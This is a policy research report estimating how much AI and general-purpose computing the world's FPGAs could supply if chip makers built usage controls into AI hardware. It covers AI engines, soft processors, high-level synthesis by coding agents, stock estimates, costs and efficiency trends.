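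The U280, the U50C and the Versal chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have no AI engines. These Versal chips include the V80, on which Zhang and colleagues project 6.55 times the A100's generation speed, and the chip on which FlightLLM was 1.2 times faster than an A100. Fast memory and short number formats matter more than hardened arithmetic for generating text one request at a time.

### Fixed processors that a maker could control

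AMD already sells AI engines without an FPGA around them. Its Ryzen NPU evolved from the Versal array but has no soft logic. An engine's instruction set and maximum operations per cycle are fixed at the factory, so AMD could build a usage meter or licence check into the engine, much as NVIDIA could with a GPU. The fixed controller that loads a Versal chip's bitstream could also hold such a check.

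A tensor block has no program to inspect, but it could still contain a counter that records how many multiplications it performs, because its multipliers are fixed circuits, whereas soft logic can be configured for other operations.

Controls on the AI engines would cover nearly all of the VC1902's usable AI arithmetic. By Taka's count, the engines provide 128 TOPS and the ordinary DSP blocks provide 7. If a control switched off the engines, the owner would keep about 5% of the chip's peak TOPS, plus whatever multipliers would fit in the soft logic.

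The main counterargument is that makers sell these devices as FPGAs and engineers classify them that way. Papers by Taka and by Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues call them AI-optimised FPGAs. A law that exempted FPGAs as a product class would therefore exempt the 400 vector processors on every VC1902. However, AMD calls the devices "adaptive SoCs" and contrasts them with "conventional FPGAs", so the label is a poor basis for either exempting or controlling them. A regulator would do better to name the components that need controls, whatever chip they are in.

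That would still not cover chips without AI engines. AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) gives the HBM series, which has no AI engines, a peak of 107 to 157 TOPS for 8-bit integers, as much as a VC1902. These figures presumably include multipliers built from soft logic. Scaling Taka's figure for DSP blocks gives about 39 TOPS for the largest chip in the series at 600 MHz, and half that at 300 MHz, a speed that real designs often reach. To control this arithmetic as well, AMD would have to put counters in ordinary DSP blocks, which also process radio signals and video.

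### Work other than matrix multiplication

Tensor blocks are of little use for general computing. They can't execute instructions or branch, and those in the Stratix 10 NX lack high-precision modes, which were removed to make room for low-precision arithmetic. Engineers can combine several small multipliers into a larger one, but they would still have to build everything else a processor needs from soft logic.

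AI engines are more flexible, though much slower outside the number formats they are optimised for. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, an engine does 8 multiply-and-add operations per cycle instead of 128, so the VC1902's peak falls from 128 TOPS to 8. Researchers have used the engines to simulate the atmosphere and multiply very large integers. *AMD Versal AI-Engines for fixed latency environments* (2026) describes programs, including decision trees, that select particle-collision data within microseconds. Such short response times are difficult to guarantee on a GPU.

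The engines do badly when throughput matters more than response time. *Cascade Pipeline for Leading-Order Matrix Element Evaluation* (2026) projects that a particle-physics calculation would run 34 times faster on 400 AI engines than on one CPU core. An A100 was 21.8 times faster than that projected speed and used 7.5 times less energy per result. This speed gap is much larger than the fivefold gap in 8-bit peak rates, so the engines compare less well with the A100 on work AMD did not design them for.

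Each engine's scalar processor could also run ordinary integer code. At one instruction per cycle, 400 of them at 1.25 GHz would execute 500 billion instructions a second, slightly more than the 420 billion peak of Gray's 1,680 soft processors on a VU9P. But each engine has only 16 kilobytes of memory for a program and 32 for data, which is too little for a compiler or an operating system, and splitting a large program across hundreds of engines would be hard. An array of small soft processors has much the same limits for general-purpose computing. The difference is that AMD could fit the engines with controls.

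## When the program itself becomes the circuit

Much of a soft processor's logic goes to handling instructions, which a custom CPU does far more efficiently. An engineer can instead lay out the algorithm as a circuit, with separate hardware for each step and no instructions. On work that suits this approach, an FPGA can match a CPU with 0.8 to 2.8 times the silicon area and 0.5% to 9% of the power, according to ratios from earlier papers cited in *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2026). By comparison, FPGA copies of commercial CPUs needed 390 to 700 times the silicon area. But every program needs its own circuit, and most software is very poorly suited to being turned into one.

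### Where a CPU's cycles go

*Where's the Beef?* (Sirowy and Forin, 2008) counted the cycles that a simple 2 GHz processor spent calculating the gravitational forces between 500 bodies. Each force took 900 cycles. Fetching instructions took 87% of the time and reading or writing data another 9%, which left 4% for arithmetic and loop control.

A circuit has no instructions to fetch, because its wiring determines what happens next. It can also work on many items at once. Sirowy and Forin's version had 61 pipeline stages, each working on a different pair of bodies, and finished a force every 4 cycles at 251 MHz. That is 16 nanoseconds per force, compared with 450 on the processor, so the circuit was 28 times faster. (They report 127 times, which does not follow from their cycle counts.)

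However, their processor had no cache and no pipeline. They also modelled an ideal processor that finishes one instruction every cycle. It would need 123 cycles, or 62 nanoseconds, which cuts the circuit's lead to about a factor of 4. Even this processor would spend only 42% of its time on the calculation itself.

Suppose a program applies the same 400 additions and multiplications to every item in a long list:

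- An FPGA pipeline at 300 MHz has 400 arithmetic circuits and takes in a new item every cycle. It finishes 300 million items a second, or 120 billion operations.
- A 4 GHz core executes three instructions per cycle, and 40% of them do the arithmetic. It performs 4.8 billion operations a second and finishes 12 million items.

The FPGA is 25 times faster than the CPU core, even though its clock is 13 times slower. But if the core has vector instructions that process eight items at once, it finishes 96 million items a second, and four such cores together are faster than the FPGA pipeline. Server CPUs have dozens of cores. To stay ahead, the FPGA needs room for several copies of the pipeline, or a task that CPUs handle poorly.

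### Comparing DNA sequences

Arithmetic on numbers of unusual width is one such task. A CPU's registers come in a few fixed sizes, while a circuit can use exactly as many bits as the problem needs. *GeneTEK* (Espinosa, Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compare DNA sequences by counting the single-letter edits needed to turn one into another. The usual method fills in a grid with one cell for every pair of letters. GeneTEK uses Myers's algorithm, which packs each column of the grid into a few long binary numbers and updates the whole column with a handful of logic operations and one addition.

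In GeneTEK, each worker circuit updates a column of 360 cells every clock cycle. A CPU would have to split the column across registers and pass carries between them. With 42 workers, the FPGA updates 15,120 cells per cycle, for a peak of 3,326 billion cells a second at 220 MHz. Espinosa and colleagues measured 3,176 billion. The design uses 87% of the chip's lookup tables but only 0.3% of its DSP blocks, so this speed comes from soft logic.

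The GeneTEK paper compares its FPGA design with a server containing two 32-core Intel Xeon Gold 6448Y processors running the same algorithm. The FPGA was 20% to 113% faster for sequences of 160 to 360 letters, but slower for those of 500 and 1,000. It did 36 to 111 times as much work per joule, but this comparison counts the energy used by the whole server and only part of the FPGA board. Including the rest of the board raises the FPGA's energy use by about 70% and lowers its advantage to 21 to 66 times. GeneTEK also beat programs on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, but those used different algorithms that suit this workload less well.

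### Particle physics

*FPGA Acceleration of Matrix-Element Calculations for Monte Carlo Event Generation* (Gutiérrez Arance, Carrió and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger advantage. The circuit calculates how likely a simulated collision is, in the simple case where an electron and a positron turn into two muons. It runs eight copies of a 141-cycle pipeline on an Alveo U250 card at about 110 MHz.

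| Device | Million events per second | Power | Energy per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alveo U250 FPGA | 401 | 72 W | 0.18 µJ |
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | 63 | 92 W | 1.46 µJ |
| Intel i7-13700 CPU, 24 threads | 4.2 | 110 W | 26.3 µJ |
| AMD EPYC 9474F CPU, 24 of 96 threads | 2.9 | – | – |

The test conditions favored the FPGA. The H100 drew only 92 of its rated 350 watts, which suggests that most of it was idle, and the EPYC ran a quarter of the threads it supports. The times also exclude moving data to and from the card. At 401 million events a second, transferring one 4-byte number per event takes 1.6 gigabytes a second, so ten per event would about fill the connection. The FPGA used 24-bit fixed-point numbers, which need much less circuitry than floating-point ones, and its results stayed within 1.4% of a double-precision calculation.

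The calculations for more complicated collisions did not fit on the FPGA. For the largest ones, which produce top quarks and several jets of particles, Gutiérrez Arance and colleagues could accelerate only one step. That step takes 2% to 7% of the total run time, so even an infinitely fast circuit would speed up the whole program by at most 8%.

Experiments also need fast electronics for triggers, which decide in real time which collisions to keep. For a neural network that finds particle tracks at CERN's LHCb experiment, *Comparative Analysis of FPGA and GPU Performance for Machine Learning-Based Track Reconstruction* (2025) gives 140 and 210 microjoules per event on two FPGA cards and 430 on a GPU. These figures are estimates based on theoretical FPGA throughputs and rated power. LHCb has run the first stage of its software trigger on GPUs since 2022, according to *Energy efficiency of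 a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026). *Promoting Green Computing in High Energy Physics and Astrophysics* (2026) reports that about 500 GPUs handle 30 million collisions a second.

### Search ranking at Microsoft

The best evidence from a commercial service is a decade old. *A Reconfigurable Fabric for Accelerating Large-Scale Datacenter Services* (Putnam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Catapult project, which put an Altera Stratix V FPGA in each of 1,632 servers and moved much of the Bing search engine's ranking software onto the FPGAs. Each server had two 12-core Xeons. Adding the FPGA let the server rank 95% more pages at a similar response time, or cut the slowest response times by 29% at the same load.

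The cards and their network added less than 30% to the cost of owning a server, and Microsoft limited them to 10% of the server's power. Throughput per watt therefore rose by at least 77%, and throughput per dollar by at least 50%. These gains are much smaller than those in genomics or physics, but they were measured for a whole server running a real service, including the work that stayed on the CPUs. Microsoft went on to install FPGAs across its new servers, according to *FPGA Compute Acceleration Is First About Energy Efficiency*, a commentary on the project.

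### Area and power at equal performance

To estimate carbon footprints, Sudarshan and colleagues needed the area and power of an FPGA relative to another chip with the same performance.

| Compared with | Task | FPGA area, other chip = 1 | FPGA power, other chip = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Random numbers | 2.8 | 0.005 |
| CPU | Signal filter | 2.38 | 0.011 |
| CPU | Llama 2 language model | 0.78 | 0.086 |
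| GPU | Recurrent network, tuned for speed | 4.39 | 1.02 |
| GPU | Recurrent network, tuned for energy | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| GPU | LHCb track finding | 0.377 | 0.489 |
| ASIC | Neural networks | 4 | 3 |
| ASIC | Image processing | 7.42 | 1.25 |
| ASIC | Encryption | 1 | 1 |

Sudarshan and colleagues did not measure any of these ratios themselves. The CPU rows rely on papers from 2009, 2024 and 2025, the recurrent networks on one from 2019, and the ASIC rows on a 2021 thesis. The LHCb row uses the theoretical throughputs above. They assumed a 10-nanometre process for every case, although the original chips came from many generations. In the GPU comparisons, they counted only the share of each chip in use, so the area ratios do not show how much silicon a buyer would need. They also assumed, on advice from industry, that developing and compiling an application takes roughly one to five and a half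 months in total.

The ASIC ratios look too low compared with controlled experiments. Kuon and Rose found that encryption circuits used between 4 and 26 times as much dynamic power in an FPGA as in an ASIC, whereas the table lists the two as equal. The thesis compared FPGAs loaded with a circuit for one algorithm against ASICs that stay programmable so that they can run several. Being able to load a specialized circuit is a real advantage of FPGAs, but it hides the inefficiency of their programmable wiring in this comparison.

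The encryption row also has no CPU comparison. The evidence for database work is older and less specific. Putnam and colleagues cite research in which specialised hardware was 10 to 100 times more energy-efficient than general-purpose processors, including on Memcached, a system that keeps frequently requested data in memory.

The CPU rows are the most relevant to replacing processors, and they show that the FPGA's area is close to the CPU's. But generating random numbers and filtering signals are almost ideal tasks for a circuit, and three tasks are too few to represent software in general.

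### Programs that make bad circuits

A CPU stores a rarely used instruction in a few bytes of memory, but a circuit for the same operation takes up silicon all the time, even if the program never reaches it. Gutiérrez Arance and colleagues' calculation suits an FPGA because its order of operations is fixed in advance, regardless of the data. A compiler or a web browser suits one poorly because it has a huge number of branches that each run only occasionally. An FPGA could run those branches on one shared set of circuits controlled by stored instructions, but that is a soft processor, with all its penalties.

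Even a suitable circuit is less flexible than a program. Espinosa and colleagues had to build a different version of GeneTEK for each maximum sequence length. The 1,000-letter version has room for only 15 workers and runs at 122 MHz, and their software could not build a version for longer sequences. The 360-letter version also loses speed in proportion as sequences get shorter.

Memory bandwidth is often the next limit. Sirowy and Forin gained nothing by adding more copies of their full pipeline, because one copy already used the whole 32-bit connection to memory. GeneTEK avoids this by keeping up to 10,240 sequences on the chip and comparing each new one with all of them. With fewer than about 100 stored sequences, it has to wait for data. FPGA boards with faster memory exist, but *FPGAs and Picojoules* (Borras, Barley and colleagues, 2026) describes them as hard to get running and reports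 that each generation of this memory lasts two to three years, compared with five to six for an FPGA.

Changing the program is also slow. Loading a finished circuit takes seconds, but Putnam and colleagues note that compiling one can take hours. A soft processor avoids this wait because it can run new software on the same circuit.

Published speedups probably overstate what a typical program would gain. Sirowy and Forin chose three programs because they suit FPGAs, and the physicists' largest speedup is for the simplest collision. Projects in which the FPGA was slower than a CPU are also less likely to be published. Energy data are scarce too. When Borras and colleagues tried to list the energy per operation of an AMD Versal board, they had to fill the table with question marks.

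### High-level synthesis and coding agents

High-level synthesis (HLS) reduces the design effort by turning C or C++ code into a circuit. The GeneTEK and particle-physics teams both used it. The programmer still has to add directives specifying which loops to pipeline and how to split data between memory blocks, and often has to restructure the code. *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a genomics routine in which over 40% of the lines were hardware-specific material of this kind. According to *LAAFD* (2026), long development times and the need for specialist knowledge remain the main obstacles to using FPGAs.

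AI coding agents can now do much of this tuning. Bhandwaldar and colleagues, at IBM, had teams of up to ten Claude Code agents optimise 12 small routines. The resulting circuits were about 7 times faster than the baseline on average, though the paper gives figures from 6.5 to 8.3 in different places. A typical run used 5.8 million tokens. The agents had no special training in hardware, yet they found standard tricks such as splitting an array so that a circuit can read many values at once. On one routine, they achieved a speedup of 7 to 10 times, while an existing optimised design achieved 14 to 15 times.

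*Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (Ding, Zou et al., 2026) tested whether agents need HLS at all. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given a correct but slow C++ version of each task and up to five rounds of an hour each. For each of nine tasks, each agent designed one circuit through HLS and another directly in a hardware description language. Three of the 18 direct designs failed, while all the HLS designs worked and were 2.3 times faster on average. Letting the agents edit the generated circuits raised this to 2.6 times. HLS also nearly closed the gap between the two models, presumably because it already contains much of the knowledge that the weaker model lacked.

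Faster circuits were not always more efficient. In a task that removed duplicate detections of the same object in an image, Gemini's HLS design was 12 times faster than its direct design but used 22 times as many lookup tables, so it did only about half as much work per table. The slower design might be the better choice for filling an FPGA with parallel copies. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

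These results show that agents can turn a small, working C++ routine into a good circuit within hours. The agents still have to wait for the FPGA software, and on one of Ding and colleagues' tasks they found no improvement because each simulation took nearly all the allowed time. Neither team compared its circuits with a CPU or started from a complete application. To move ordinary server software onto FPGAs, a person or an agent would still have to find the parts that suit a circuit and run the rest on a processor.

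## How much computing the world's FPGAs could supply

The large FPGAs now in service could supply AI computing equal to perhaps 90,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, about 0.2% of what the world's AI chips provide. If they instead ran ordinary software on soft processors, they could replace about 170,000 server CPUs, or 0.3% of the stock. Both figures are this report's own estimates and assume that every large FPGA is diverted from its current use. The number of FPGAs in service is the most uncertain input, so the tables below give low, middle and high values for each step.

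### How many large FPGAs are in service

FPGA makers publish their revenue but not the number of lookup tables they ship, and some of their revenue figures include other chips. The inputs in this table are round-number assumptions, not figures from company accounts. The unit of capacity is one VU9P, the large data-centre FPGA on which Gray ran 1,680 soft processors, which has about 1.2 million lookup tables.

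| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World FPGA sales per year | $5 billion | $7 billion | $9 billion |
| Share spent on large devices | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Price per 1.2 million lookup tables | $5,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Years in service | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| **Large FPGAs in service** | **1.25 million** | **5.6 million** | **27 million** |

In the middle column, buyers spend $2.8 billion a year on 700,000 large devices, which adds up to 5.6 million devices over eight years.

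The high result is 22 times the low one, but the true value would reach either extreme only if all four assumptions were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the likely range is roughly fivefold, from 2.6 million to 12 million. Price is the hardest input to estimate, because a customer who orders thousands of chips pays far less per chip than one who orders a few.

Small FPGAs account for the other 60% of spending in the middle column. If they offer as much logic per dollar as large ones, counting them would multiply the middle figure by 2.5. But each small chip has room for only a few soft processors and needs its own board and memory, so most of the added logic would be very hard to use.

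More seriously, most large FPGAs are already in use in base stations, network switches and test equipment. Their owners would have to find something else to do those jobs. If only a tenth of the FPGAs were free, every total below would be a tenth as large.

### Soft processors

For comparison, suppose a standard server CPU has 100 cores, each as fast as the 4.3 GHz Haswell core in Wong's tests. Using a Haswell core favours the FPGA, because newer cores are faster. Suppose also that the world's servers together equal 50 million of these standard CPUs, that soft processors can use 70% of an FPGA's lookup tables, close to the share in Gray's array, and that one ALM equals one lookup table.

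| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft processor | Wong's out-of-order design | Nios II/f with caches | GRVI, in Gray's array |
| Suitable software | Ordinary integer programs | Ordinary integer programs | Integer programs of up to 8 kilobytes |
| Lookup tables per core | 28,700 | 4,400 | about 480 |
| Cores per FPGA | 29 | 190 | 1,680 |
| Haswell cores matched per FPGA | 0.6 | 3.2 | 26 |
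| Server CPUs matched per FPGA | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| **Server CPUs matched by all large FPGAs** | **7,500** | **170,000** | **7 million** |
| **Share of all server CPUs** | **0.015%** | **0.3%** | **14%** |

The middle column starts from Wong's finding that a Nios II/f at 245 MHz runs larger integer programs at about a hundredth of the speed of a Haswell core. At 445 MHz, which the Nios II/f reaches on Agilex 5, it would run them at about a sixtieth of that core's speed, so 190 copies would match 3.2 Haswell cores. This estimate is optimistic for a full chip. Designs at a recent FPGA conference averaged 275 MHz, according to Langhammer and colleagues, and at that speed the 190 copies would match 2 cores. They would also have to share a few memory channels.

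The high column applies to very little software. A web server or a database, for example, does not fit in 8 kilobytes. The 14% is an upper limit for work that splits into thousands of tiny integer programs.

Silicon area gives a partial check. At 65 nanometres, a chip with 1.2 million ALMs and the usual share of hard blocks would occupy about 3,600 square millimetres, as much as 71 Nehalem cores. Wong's soft processor needs about 36 times the silicon of a Nehalem for equal throughput, so the FPGA would match two Nehalem cores, or 1.2 Haswell cores. That lies between the low and middle columns. (It is a weak check, because both calculations rely on Wong's benchmark results.)

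An FPGA filled with copies of commercial CPUs would supply much less computing. The same area of silicon could hold about 280 hard Atom cores, but the FPGA version of the Atom that Wong, Betz and Rose studied needs 700 times the area for the same work. The whole FPGA would therefore supply as much computing as 0.4 of a hard Atom core, or about 0.04 of a Haswell core, which is a fifteenth of the low estimate.

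Soft processors are even less useful for AI. Langhammer and colleagues also built a general version of their core with floating-point hardware, which takes up 494 ALMs and five memory blocks. An FPGA of this size has room for about 1,700 of them. If each core matched the 49 million floating-point operations a second that the specialised version achieved on a small matrix problem, together they would perform 83 billion a second. An H100's peak is 24,000 times as high, so all 5.6 million FPGAs would match about 230 H100s. This comparison favours the H100, because it sets 32-bit arithmetic against the H100's 8-bit peak and because larger matrices would keep the cores busier. But even if the total were ten times as high, it would equal only a few thousand H100s.

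### Programs laid out as circuits

An FPGA does far better when the program becomes the circuit, but the result depends almost entirely on the program. Three of the measured cases give a range:

- **Search ranking (low).** Microsoft's FPGA let a server with 24 CPU cores rank 95% more pages. It therefore did the work of about 23 cores, or 0.2 of a current server CPU. Those cores are more than a decade old, so the true figure is lower.
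- **DNA comparison (middle).** GeneTEK was 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as a server with 64 cores on sequences of up to 360 letters. That is the work of 77 to 136 cores, or about one current CPU.
- **Particle collisions (high).** The circuit for muon pairs was 138 times as fast as an AMD EPYC running a quarter of its threads. If the EPYC became four times as fast with all its threads in use, the FPGA would still match 35 of these 48-core chips, or 17 current CPUs.

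Multiplying these by the low, middle and high stocks gives 250,000, 5.6 million and 460 million server CPUs. The last figure is nine times the world's supply, but there is no demand for that many muon pairs. FPGAs can replace CPUs only on work that somebody wants done, and the suitable tasks probably make up a small share of it. If they account for 5% of what servers do, FPGAs can displace at most 5% of server CPUs, or 2.5 million, however fast the circuits are.

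The middle value is still about 30 times the middle value for soft processors. Most of the general-purpose computing that FPGAs could realistically take over is therefore in a few specialised fields where companies already use them, such as genomics, signal processing and encryption.

### AI arithmetic

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's, leaving out any gain from skipping zeros. It counts an A100, which peaks at 624 TOPS, as 0.315 of an H100, so the H100's peak is about 1,980 TOPS.

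By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI estimates about 16 million were in operation. According to Epoch AI figures reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), more than 60 very large sites had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million, but this figure is rough because some of the sites were still under construction. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a growth rate of 2.6 times a year. At that rate, the 16 to 20 million would have become 38 to 48 million by December 2026. The estimates here use 40 million.

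For FPGAs, the calculation uses delivered TOPS, not peak TOPS. It assumes that an H100 also delivers half its peak, or about 1,000 TOPS.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large FPGAs in service | 1.25 million | 5.6 million | 27 million |
| Share with hardened AI arithmetic (assumed) | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| TOPS delivered by each of these | 68 | 77 | 166 |
| TOPS delivered by each of the others (assumed) | 5 | 10 | 20 |
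| **Total, H100-equivalents** | **8,000** | **94,000** | **1.5 million** |
| **Share of AI computing** | **0.02%** | **0.2%** | **4%** |

The low and middle values for hardened arithmetic are Taka's results for the Stratix 10 NX and the VC1902. The high value assumes that every FPGA with hardened arithmetic is a VC2802 running at 82% of its peak, the share that *AIE4ML* reports for second-generation AI engines. For ordinary FPGAs, the middle value of 10 TOPS is about half what the DSP blocks in AMD's largest HBM device could do at 300 MHz.

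In the middle column, devices with hardened arithmetic circuits make up a tenth of the FPGAs but supply almost half of the total. In the high column, they supply nearly three-quarters. Controls on those circuits would therefore remove much of the AI computing that FPGAs could offer.

The middle estimate for all large FPGAs, 94,000 H100-equivalents, is about half the average capacity of the sites that Liang describes. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, so four or five days of those shipments would match the FPGA total. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, seven times the FPGA total.

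Calculating how many FPGAs would be needed avoids relying on the uncertain estimate of how many exist. Supplying 1% of the world's AI computing, or 400,000 H100-equivalents, would require 400 million TOPS. That would take 5.2 million VC1902s or 40 million ordinary large FPGAs, and 40 million is more than even the high estimate of how many exist.

Counting only arithmetic probably overstates how much computing FPGAs could supply compared with AI chips. Thirteen VC1902s deliver as many TOPS as one H100, but together they have only two-thirds of the memory bandwidth of one A100, an older and slower GPU. The gap is likely to widen with newer AI chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Li's index also counts memory and communication between chips, so on this measure recent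 AI chips have improved faster than their arithmetic speed alone.

### Costs that the ratios leave out

An FPGA also needs a board, a power supply, memory and a connection to other chips. In the middle case, an FPGA running soft processors does 3% of the work of a server CPU, so matching a server with two CPUs takes 67 FPGAs, all of which need this supporting hardware.

Gray's array drew up to 40 watts, and Epoch AI notes that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips because of overheads such as cooling. At 80 watts each, the 67 FPGAs would draw 5.4 kilowatts and use 47,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $4,700 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. With the same overheads, two server CPUs rated at 400 watts each would draw 1.6 kilowatts, and their electricity would cost $1,400 a year.

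The table repeats this calculation for the other cases at the middle price of $4,000 per FPGA. It uses 165 watts for a VC1902 and 72 watts for an ordinary FPGA doing AI work, which is the power of the card in the muon-pair test.

| Goal | FPGAs needed | Price of the FPGAs | Power with overheads | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a two-CPU server, Wong's design | 333 | $1.3 million | 27 kW | $23,000 |
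| Match a two-CPU server, Nios II/f | 67 | $270,000 | 5.4 kW | $4,700 |
| Match a two-CPU server, GRVI | 8 | $32,000 | 0.6 kW | $560 |
| Match an H100, VC1902s | 13 | $52,000 | 4.3 kW | $3,800 |
| Match an H100, ordinary FPGAs | 100 | $400,000 | 14 kW | $13,000 |

The GRVI array would use less electricity than the server it replaces, because a fast CPU uses a lot of energy to run each program quickly, which GRVI is not designed to do.

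In most of these cases the chips cost far more than the electricity. In the Nios II/f case, buying the FPGAs costs as much as powering them for 57 years. New AI data centres are similar. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. The purchase price would be prohibitive for someone buying FPGAs for general computing, but someone who already owned them would mainly pay for electricity, about three times as much as for a server.

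Boards and memory add further to the cost. Sixty-seven FPGAs need 67 sets of memory chips, and any data shared by programs on different FPGAs has to be stored more than once. Memory has also become scarce. According to Epoch AI, demand for memory for AI chips pushed up the prices of smartphones, cars and game consoles in 2025, because their memory comes from the same manufacturers.

Links between chips matter most for training. Chips training a large model have to exchange results throughout the run, and spreading one H100's work over 13 or 100 devices forces far more of this traffic to travel between chips. Most FPGAs sit in equipment that has nothing comparable to an AI cluster's network, so the 94,000 H100-equivalents could not act as a single training cluster unless someone built one.

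The purchase price is high except for AI work on VC1902s. Epoch AI uses a price of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025, and the same arithmetic would take $52,000 of VC1902s, only twice as much. That assumes $4,000 per VC1902, which is a guess, and a buyer of small quantities might pay several times that. Still, needing more silicon does not raise the price in proportion, partly because NVIDIA earns a large margin on its GPUs.

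### How long a fixed penalty lasts

Inefficiency alone may not keep FPGAs from mattering, because the computing needed for a given AI task keeps falling, which makes inefficient hardware more useful over time. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% each quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

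For example, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, a 750-fold drop.

If costs fall by a factor *r* each year, hardware that is *P* times less efficient can run today's AI at today's cost after ln *P* / ln *r* years. If costs fall 13-fold a year, this takes 1.8 years for hardware that is 100 times less efficient and 2.4 years for hardware that is 500 times less efficient, a difference of only about seven months.

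The 13-fold rate is too high for a fixed stock of FPGAs, though, because it describes falling prices, which partly reflect better chips. Existing FPGAs don't get faster when new GPUs come out. Epoch AI found that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of about 8.7 a year from better models, better software and other causes.

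*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate. It finds that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and that better algorithms account for a factor of about 3 a year once cheaper hardware is excluded. The table shows how long different penalties would last at each rate. The 38-fold penalty is the average extra silicon that Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz measured for neural-network accelerators.

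| Penalty | 13-fold a year | 8.7-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1.4 years | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 | 1.8 years | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 500 | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |

The slowest rate is probably the safest to assume for existing FPGAs. Some of the savings on GPUs come from shorter number formats, which an FPGA's fixed multipliers may not support, and from serving many users at once, which needs more arithmetic capacity than most FPGAs have. Competition between AI companies can also lower prices without reducing the amount of computing needed. But small models suit FPGAs unusually well, because more of the weights fit in the chip's own memory.

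If the computing needed for a given AI task falls 3-fold a year, the world's FPGAs, equivalent to 94,000 H100s in the middle estimate, could in two years do AI work that takes about 850,000 H100s today. If it falls 8.7-fold a year, they could do the work of 7 million. Neither rate would bring FPGAs closer to the frontier, because the owners of new AI chips get the same efficiency gains and are also adding chips. If AI capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the FPGA stock stays the same, the FPGAs' share falls from 0.2% to 0.03% in two years.

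A fixed penalty therefore delays access to a given capability but does not prevent it. A small and shrinking share of the world's computing is reassuring if the regulator fears a model more powerful than anyone else's. It is less reassuring if the regulator fears a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, because the delay might be only a few years.

Roodman's trend covers the computing needed to run models, not to train them. Someone with FPGAs could benefit from a more efficient new model only after somebody else had trained it on better hardware and released its weights. The trend also doesn't apply to ordinary software. A database query takes about as much computing this year as last, so the penalty for soft processors doesn't shrink.

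### Older processors without controls

Built-in controls would presumably start with new chips, so all the processors already sold would lack them. Epoch AI's sales tables allow a direct comparison for AI chips. The FPGA rows in this table use the estimates above.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Middle FPGA estimate = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All large FPGAs, middle estimate | 94,000 | 1 |
| A100s sold in 2022 and 2023 | 280,000 | 3 |
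| All large FPGAs, high estimate | 1.5 million | 16 |
| H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024 | 3.6 million | 38 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 210 |

The A100s alone could supply three times as much AI computing as the middle estimate for FPGAs, and engineers would not have to design any circuits to use them. Even the high FPGA estimate is less than half the total for H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024. The GPU figures are also more reliable than those for FPGAs. Most of Epoch AI's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, though its totals include chips that have failed or are no longer in use.

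Consumer GPUs add to the uncontrolled stock, and Epoch AI's sales data do not include them. If a gaming card has a peak of 200 TOPS, a million such cards equal about 100,000 H100s, slightly more than the middle FPGA estimate. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less. A scheme limited to data-centre chips would permanently exempt consumer GPUs.

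The imbalance is larger for ordinary software. The assumed 50 million server CPUs could do about 300 times as much work as all large FPGAs running soft processors, even without counting PCs and phones. A used server would give anyone who wanted general-purpose computing without controls far more of it for far less money.

The advantage of older chips shrinks with time. If AI capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and all new chips carried controls, today's chips would make up 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. They would also wear out and become expensive to run. Epoch AI estimates that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a four-year-old GPU would need nearly four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work.

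FPGA makers, by contrast, would keep selling chips without controls. FPGAs could in principle become the larger source, but probably not soon. If the remaining stock of 40 million H100-equivalents halved every year, it would take almost nine years to fall to 94,000. If it shrank by 30% a year, it would take 17.

New production could shorten that time. The middle estimate assumes annual sales of 70,000 FPGAs with hardened AI arithmetic, which would add about 5,400 H100-equivalents a year. If controls made these devices attractive and buyers spent $10 billion a year on them at the assumed price of $4,000 each, those purchases would add about 190,000 H100-equivalents a year, twice the middle estimate for the whole existing stock. The same spending on ordinary FPGAs would add only 25,000.
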